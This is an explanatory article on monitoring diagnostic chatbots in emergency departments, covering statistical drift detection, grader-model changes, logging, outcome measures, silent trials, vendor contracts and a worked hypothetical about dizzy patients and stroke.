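Doctors should therefore read every case in which the new version drops a cannot-miss diagnosis, without waiting for a statistically significant result. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing, memory and escalation in systems built on language models, similarly treats outcomes that change after an update as a guide to which requests need inspection, not as failures in themselves. If the new version has dropped aortic dissection from a list, a doctor can rerun the case ten times and see within minutes whether the omission recurs.

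### Limiting false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and staff would soon start to ignore them. If it tested ten complaints separately each day, at least one test would give a false alarm on about 40% of days, assuming the tests were independent.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common industry practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level each time a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test, repeated enough times, will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model, so the share of runs with a false alarm approaches 100%.

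A control chart reduces the number of false alarms. Staff plot each day's score and draw limits around its usual range, often three standard deviations either side of the average. They investigate any score outside the limits. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of monitoring to software that predicts blood-culture results in the ED (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*). *State of the AI* describes a radiology service that uses control charts in its weekly monitoring.

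Wider limits also delay alarms about real changes, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* treats this trade-off as central to chart design. The table assumes that a hospital runs the same 100 cases once a day, the score varies between runs as much as Doctorina's did (a standard deviation of 2.7 points), and accuracy then falls by five points.

| Rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the fall |
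|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 18 a year | 2 days |
| Daily score, limits at three standard deviations | 1 a year | 8 days |
| Weekly average of the daily scores, same kind of limits | 1 in 7 years | about a week |

The weekly average is better than the daily score for detecting a fall of this size. A fall of 15 points would show up on the daily chart almost at once, so both are worth keeping.

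Alert limits need to allow for how much an unchanged model's scores vary between runs. *ClinicalBench* (2026) outlines a plan in which a hospital checks accuracy in each category of question every month and raises an alert if any category's score moves more than five points from a rolling baseline. In a category of 100 cases, two runs of an unchanged model that varied as much as Doctorina would differ by five points about one time in five. A rolling baseline can also hide a slow decline, because it falls along with the scores. Comparing each month's results with those from when the hospital approved the model avoids this.

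Sequential tests allow staff to look at the results as often as they like. Suppose the approved model gets 80% of the test cases right. The software draws a case at random, runs it, and updates an evidence score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.25 after a wrong answer and by 0.9375 after a right one. While accuracy stays at 80%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1

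so the score has no tendency to rise. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the test continues. If accuracy falls to 75%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 400 answers, and if it falls to 60%, after about 60.

In Li's simulations, a more elaborate test of this kind gave false alarms in 3% of the runs without a change, compared with 75% for the repeated test. However, tests of this kind are less sensitive each time the data are checked. Kotawala found that allowing for repeated checks roughly doubled the threshold that a difference between two models had to pass.

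### When the set ages or leaks

An old test set can still show that a model has changed, because the cases stay the same. But it becomes a worse guide to the model's accuracy on current patients, because the ED may adopt a new troponin test, change its note template or start to see a different population. The cases may also become too easy for newer models.

*ClinicalBench* suggests checking the system each year against a refreshed reference standard. The hospital could replace a fifth of its cases every year. It should first run the version in use on both the outgoing and incoming cases, so that it doesn't mistake a harder set for a worse model.

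Test cases that leak into a vendor's training data can inflate the next release's score. Staff can also inflate it by repeatedly adjusting the prompt until it does well on the test set. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one. If a new version gains eight points on the permanent cases but only one on recent visits, the hospital should not count on the eight-point gain.

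### When the grading model changes

When a hospital uses a language model to grade the chatbot's answers, a change in the grader can look like a change in the chatbot. Suppose that, of 500 answers, a slightly stricter new grader rejects 15 that the old one accepted. The chatbot appears to have lost 15 cases and gained none. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value below 0.0001, which looks like strong evidence that diagnosis has got worse, although the chatbot's answers are as good as before.

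Changes in how strictly a model grades seem to be common between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Strictness changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The shifts may be smaller in a hospital, because grading diagnoses is less subjective than grading essays.

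The simplest protection is to grade the stored answers again. If the hospital grades both March's and June's answers with June's grader, a general change in strictness affects both sets. This works only if the hospital has kept the full text of the old answers, because old scores alone can't be corrected.

The new grader may still be worse than the old one, or favour one chatbot version's style. To check, doctors grade a fixed sample of answers once, and each new grader then grades the same sample. Sunkavalli found that re-grading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, and that detecting the smallest took about 100.

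Li tested whether such a sample can show which of the two models has changed, the one being tested or the one grading it. Software repeatedly sent the grader 200 human-graded items alongside the new work. A change in the tested model can't affect the grades of these old items, so if those grades shift, the grader must have changed. When Li gave a grader stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in 110 of 120 simulated runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another.

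The accuracy of Li's method depended heavily on sample size and the frequency of checks. In a related simulation with only 50 items and less frequent checks, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. The material was general chatbot answers and summaries, so a hospital shouldn't assume 200 items would be enough for diagnoses.

Before acting on an apparent decline, the hospital can also have doctors grade the lost and gained cases without telling them which version wrote each answer. If 10% of 470 cases were lost and 5% gained, two doctors could split the resulting 70 or so cases and grade them in a few days.

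## What to monitor in live care and how to respond

A fixed test set contains old notes, so a model's score can stay the same while its answers get worse for new kinds of patients or for notes written in a new template. The score also stays the same if doctors start using the tool differently, for example by pasting in every note instead of only the puzzling ones, or by adding the diagnosis they already suspect.

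*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem of this kind in an intensive care unit in Bern that used BEACON, software that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, BEACON's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving. BEACON's developers had looked for this effect and found it minor, but their test left out many of the time points at which measurements were missing.

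### What to record for each use

Researchers found the fault in Bern because the hospital had kept a record of every prediction. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for such records. An ED could fill in its nine fields as follows.

| MedLog field | What an ED would store for a diagnostic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and a number identifying the record |
| Model | Exact model identifier and version |
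| User | The doctor or program that sent the request |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | The note, the full prompt and the settings |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved documents and any visible reasoning |
| Outputs | The list of diagnoses as the doctor saw it |
| Outcomes | The doctor's decision, tests, discharge diagnosis and later visits |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments |

The software sends each record in several messages. It sends the first when the request starts, so there is a record even if the request fails, and later messages add the answer and the outcome.

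An ED should also record the doctor's leading diagnosis before and after the doctor reads the chatbot's answer. Without the earlier diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the doctor accepted the chatbot's advice or had already reached the same conclusion. Typing it every time would annoy busy doctors, but the software could ask for it in a random sample of one in 20 uses.

Retrieved documents are easy to overlook in monitoring. In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026) gave models a hospital's own policy on where chest-pain patients should go after the ED. The recommendations moved closer to the physicians', but the remaining errors shifted from too much caution to too little, mainly because of an observation pathway the hospital did not have. Editing such a policy changes the answers even though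 the model and instructions stay the same. The hospital can trace the cause only if it has kept the text the model received.

Full logs take up space and contain sensitive information. MedLog allows a hospital to store a pointer to the patient's record instead of a copy. The hospital can also keep full detail after a major update and only a sample at other times. The pointer has to lead to the version of the note that existed when the doctor used the chatbot, because staff often edit notes later.

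None of the four MedLog pilots involved a diagnostic chatbot, but in the closest one, in San Diego, a language model answered questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from the notes. An ED could use its own log in the same way to measure how much a chatbot's answers about current patients vary from run to run.

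A log covers only software that the hospital controls, so it has no record of a doctor pasting a note into ChatGPT in a browser. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools in the organisation, which would at least show the hospital which tools it isn't logging.

### Outcome measures and their delays

To judge accuracy, the hospital has to link the chatbot's answers to what happened to the patients. Some results arrive within hours, but the measures available soonest are weak evidence of whether the diagnosis was right.

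| Measure | When the result arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the discharge diagnosis | The same day for patients who go home, days or weeks for those admitted | The doctor may have taken the diagnosis from the chatbot |
| Return visit or later admission with a cannot-miss diagnosis | Days to weeks | Patients may go to another hospital, or fall ill after the visit |
| Tests ordered | Hours | More tests can mean better or worse care |
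| Admissions | Hours | Admissions also depend on free beds |
| Use and override | At once | Doctors may be right to ignore the advice |
| Results by age, sex and language | As long as the underlying measure takes | Small groups vary widely by chance |

Comparing the chatbot's answer with the discharge diagnosis is most useful for admitted patients, because other doctors have had time to run tests and reconsider the diagnosis. When a patient goes home from the ED, the doctor who read the chatbot's answer also writes the discharge diagnosis, so the two may agree only because the answer persuaded the doctor.

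Return visits are better evidence of serious misses, but there are few for any one disease. In the chest-pain data that Wu and colleagues used, the 94 most common main diagnoses covered only half of the 9,302 visits, an average of about 50 visits each. A hospital should therefore count return visits for all cannot-miss diagnoses together and have a doctor read each case to judge whether the condition was already present at the first visit.

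Test orders can give an early warning. UCSF's *When It Comes to Emergency Care, ChatGPT Overprescribes* (2024) reported that an earlier ChatGPT recommended treatment too readily, and an update could bring back a similar tendency. The number of tests needs to be compared with what they find. If CT scans for pulmonary embolism rise from 100 to 150 a month and the number of clots found rises from 10 to 11, most of the extra scans were probably unnecessary. If the number of clots found rises to 15, the chatbot may be helping.

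It can also be unclear whether the software caused the extra tests. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test (a blood test for failing circulation) within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors and BEACON may have detected the same deterioration independently.

Override rates are just as ambiguous. In a study on a tetanus ward in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, possibly because those patients were so obviously ill. A fall in use, like the one in the Shaked pilot, can also distort the other measures. If doctors stop consulting the chatbot about simple cases, its logged accuracy will drop even though the model is as good as before.

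*The EM Physician's AI Stack* (He, 2026), written for the American College of Emergency Physicians, advises doctors to ask how a tool's performance varies by age, sex, language and other characteristics. An average can hide a serious problem in a small group, but accuracy measured in that group alone is imprecise. If the chatbot is right for 70% of 2,000 patients, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with about nine for the 100 of them who speak little English.

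Something similar happened in Bern, where BEACON was worse at telling which women would deteriorate than which men would. The gap briefly crossed a warning threshold. The pilot included only 64 women, or about 11 in each 18-day period, and Noori and colleagues think the spike was probably due to small numbers.

A hospital can't track every measure, so it has to choose. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel chose measures for UCSF's AI note-taking software. The panel rated each candidate from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. For ED diagnosis, later admissions with a cannot-miss diagnosis should easily meet the importance threshold, but may fall short on feasibility if the hospital can't obtain neighbouring hospitals' records.

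### Complaints and ratings

Incident reports cost little to collect, but they miss many problems. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they seldom know an AI tool was involved, as Joyce and colleagues point out. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that regular reporting also entirely misses weaker performance in particular groups.

Doctors also give less voluntary feedback once a chatbot is in routine use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports this at a Brussels hospital that extended its chatbot from 28 pilot users to 1,028, and concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. An ED should still have a button for reporting a strange answer, but a month without reports is weak evidence that the answers were good.

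### When good advice changes the outcome

If a chatbot's advice changes the treatment, it can also change the outcome the hospital uses to judge the chatbot. Suppose it lists a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage in the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke, for 100 patients. Often no test can confirm one afterwards, so the hospital checks how many of the patients later have a stroke. Ten would have one without treatment, but the doctors treat all 100 and only two do. The chatbot seems to have been wrong about the other 98, even though the treatment it prompted prevented eight strokes.

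An update then makes the chatbot worse. It lists the condition for 100 other patients, only four of whom would have a stroke without treatment. The doctors distrust the new answers and treat nobody, so all four have strokes, and the worse version looks twice as accurate by the hospital's measure.

The chatbot's advice can also affect which conditions doctors find, so hospital records may understate how often it misses them. Suppose 40 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the chatbot lists it for 30 of them. Doctors scan those 30 and find every clot. They scan only five of the other ten, find clots in all five, and send the rest home undiagnosed. The hospital's records show 35 embolisms, of which the chatbot missed five, or 14%. Its true miss rate is ten out of 40, or 25%. Some of the five undiagnosed patients may come back, but others will recover, die at home or go elsewhere.

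Makers of older risk software face the same difficulty, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) calls confounding by medical interventions. A hospital can reduce it by having doctors review a random sample of visits, including those in which the chatbot raised no alarm. The reviewers should first read the record without the chatbot's answer. This review helps find missed diagnoses, but it can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

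To find out how good a chatbot's answers are when nobody acts on them, a hospital has to withhold them from staff for some patients. The BEACON trial compares periods in which staff receive the alerts with periods in which they do not. An ED could record the chatbot's answers but hide them from staff in randomly chosen weeks, as a good trial of Shaked would, and then check them against patients' outcomes. Withholding the answers is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the tool improves care.

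### Stanford's in-house system

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest published accounts of monitoring a language model in daily use. It describes ChatEHR, which lets clinicians at Stanford Health Care ask questions about a patient's record from inside the record system. ChatEHR became widely available in September 2025. By December, 1,075 people had completed the training, and users had held about 23,000 sessions.

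ChatEHR also runs seven fixed tasks, such as checking whether a patient might suit hospice care. For a new task, Stanford builds a set of cases with clinician-checked answers and reruns it when a vendor updates or retires the model. Staff also periodically re-extract data for some of the same patients and compare it with the stored copy. This can reveal a broken data connection or a change in how staff write notes.

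The chat tool was harder to monitor because no benchmark could anticipate everything users would ask. Stanford therefore sorts the logged questions by task and looks for errors in the most common tasks. Users most often asked for summaries. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements the record didn't support) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements the record contradicted) per summary. Half had no more than one such error.

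A language model produced these figures. In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each passage of a summary with the most similar passages in the patient's record, and the later estimate used the same method. If the search missed the right passage, a true statement could be counted as a hallucination. The count is therefore more useful for tracking a trend than as an exact error rate, and tracking a trend requires keeping the same checking model.

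Only about 5% of users rated answers, and about two-thirds of their ratings for summaries were positive. Since half of the sampled summaries contained at least two apparent errors, users probably missed some errors or considered them minor. Many errors in the pilot involved the order of events or confused numbers, such as laboratory values. Shah and colleagues worry that users will check less as they get used to the tool, and suggest tracking how often they open the source documents. An ED could easily adopt this measure, though a doctor who has just examined the patient may not need to open them.

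*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework behind this work. The framework covers whether the system runs properly, produces accurate output, and benefits clinicians and patients. For each measure, the plan states who must act when it changes and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a problem for hospitals with fewer resources.

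### Vanderbilt's dashboard

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a dashboard called VAMOS to monitor all its AI tools. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) designed it in nine sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working version (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*). Staff set acceptable limits for measures such as accuracy, fairness and responses to alerts. When a tool crosses a limit, staff can investigate, correct it, warn its users or pause it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*.

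The dashboard example was a program that predicts readmissions. Its predictions are easy to check because each patient either returns or does not. A list of diagnoses needs grading before it can appear on such a dashboard, and the grader needs monitoring too.

Vanderbilt has made VAMOS open source and is forming a network of hospitals to share results. Sharing results could be especially useful for chatbots, because many hospitals depend on the same few models. If five EDs see fewer stroke warnings in the same week, the vendor's model is a more likely cause than separate changes to each ED's notes.

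### Trying a new version without showing its answers

Before an ED switches to a new chatbot version, it can send each note to both versions and show doctors only the old version's answer. Hospitals call this silent mode. The Bern team ran BEACON in silent mode before its trial, and *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform on which every model must pass a silent trial before clinicians see its results.

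A silent trial uses current patients and the current template, unlike a fixed test set. It is also cheap to run. At Stanford's average of 16 cents a query, sending 2,000 notes to a second model would cost $320. Most of the expense is doctors' time. If the versions disagreed about a cannot-miss diagnosis in 5% of the notes, doctors would have to read 100 cases, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Running a few hundred notes through the old version twice would show how many such disagreements to expect by chance.

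A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the new answers, so after the trial the hospital could give the new version to a few doctors for a week or two before everyone gets it.

### Deciding in advance who acts

The hospital should write its response plan before anything goes wrong. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists what such a plan needs, including baseline performance, alert thresholds, responsible people and criteria for going back to an earlier version or retiring the tool. Without a threshold, staff who like the chatbot may keep putting off a response.

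Joyce and colleagues recommend one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, with a separate team to oversee them. In an ED, one named doctor should also be able to switch the chatbot off without calling a meeting, with a deputy for nights and weekends. A patient could die if the doctor waits too long, whereas an unnecessary shutdown would leave the department without a useful second opinion for a few days.

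Emergency doctors should find it easy to resume care without the chatbot, because they worked without it until recently. This becomes harder if they lose practice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this loss of skill could make it difficult to take a model offline, and suggest requiring staff to do important tasks regularly without AI. Weeks with the chatbot's answers hidden would provide this practice and also serve the evaluation.

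The hospital can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still offers it, which depends on the contract. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), a law firm's guide, says contracts should settle how the parties will manage updates, retraining and version control. For a diagnostic chatbot, the useful terms are fairly specific:

- Written notice before any change to the model, the safety filters or the hidden instructions.
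- A period, ideally at least three months, in which both the old and the new version are available.
- The exact model version attached to every answer.
- An error message, rather than an automatic switch, when a model retires.
- Prompt notice of server faults that may have affected answers.

Another law firm, Thompson Coburn, advises health care organizations in *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* to have the vendor promise that updates will not "materially reduce existing functionality". That wording may not help an ED much, because a chatbot that still produces five diagnoses for every patient has arguably kept its functionality, even if it has stopped listing strokes. A right to keep using the old version is easier to enforce, though a small hospital may have to get that right through a reseller or a group of buyers.

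### An alarm about dizziness

Suppose an ED adopts a new release on 2 March, after it has passed the fixed test set and a two-week silent trial. The contract keeps the old release available until the end of May. On 16 March, the hospital introduces a new triage template.

Each week, doctors consult the chatbot on 50 dizzy patients, and it normally lists stroke for 35 of them. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the hospital has set its alarm at 25 or fewer, about three standard deviations below the usual count. The count is 27 in the first week of the new template and 25 in the second, which sets off the alarm.

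Waiting for missed strokes to reveal a problem would have taken far longer. If 3% of these patients have had a stroke, the ED sees about three strokes in two weeks, which is too few to show a trend.

On Monday 30 March, the doctor responsible for the chatbot switches it off for dizzy patients, as the plan requires, and tells her colleagues why. The model identifier and prompt in the log have not changed since 2 March, and the patients are no older or younger than usual. The chatbot gets its normal score on the fixed test set, but all the notes in that set use the old template.

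A programmer then takes 100 earlier notes about dizziness, puts each into both templates, and runs them through both releases. The table shows how many answers include stroke.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 71 | 68 |
| New release | 70 | 49 |

The new release and the new template cause trouble mainly when they are used together. Nurses enter "Gait: N" when they have not tested how a patient walks, but in its answers the new release treats this as a normal gait, which makes a stroke seem less likely.

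On Tuesday, the doctor returns the whole department to the old release and switches the chatbot back on for dizzy patients. Two colleagues read the records of the 48 patients whose lists had left out stroke. The ED had sent 37 of them home. The colleagues ask four to come back, and a scan shows that one has had a small stroke. The doctor who saw her had suspected an inner-ear problem before opening the chatbot, so nobody can say whether a better list would have changed the diagnosis.

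The hospital changes "N" to "not tested" and adds notes written in the new template to its test set. The new release now lists stroke for 69 of the 100 notes. After another two-week silent trial, the doctor approves it for use from 27 April, a month before the old release shuts down. If the contract had not allowed the two releases to overlap, she would have had to choose on that first Tuesday between the faulty combination and no chatbot.
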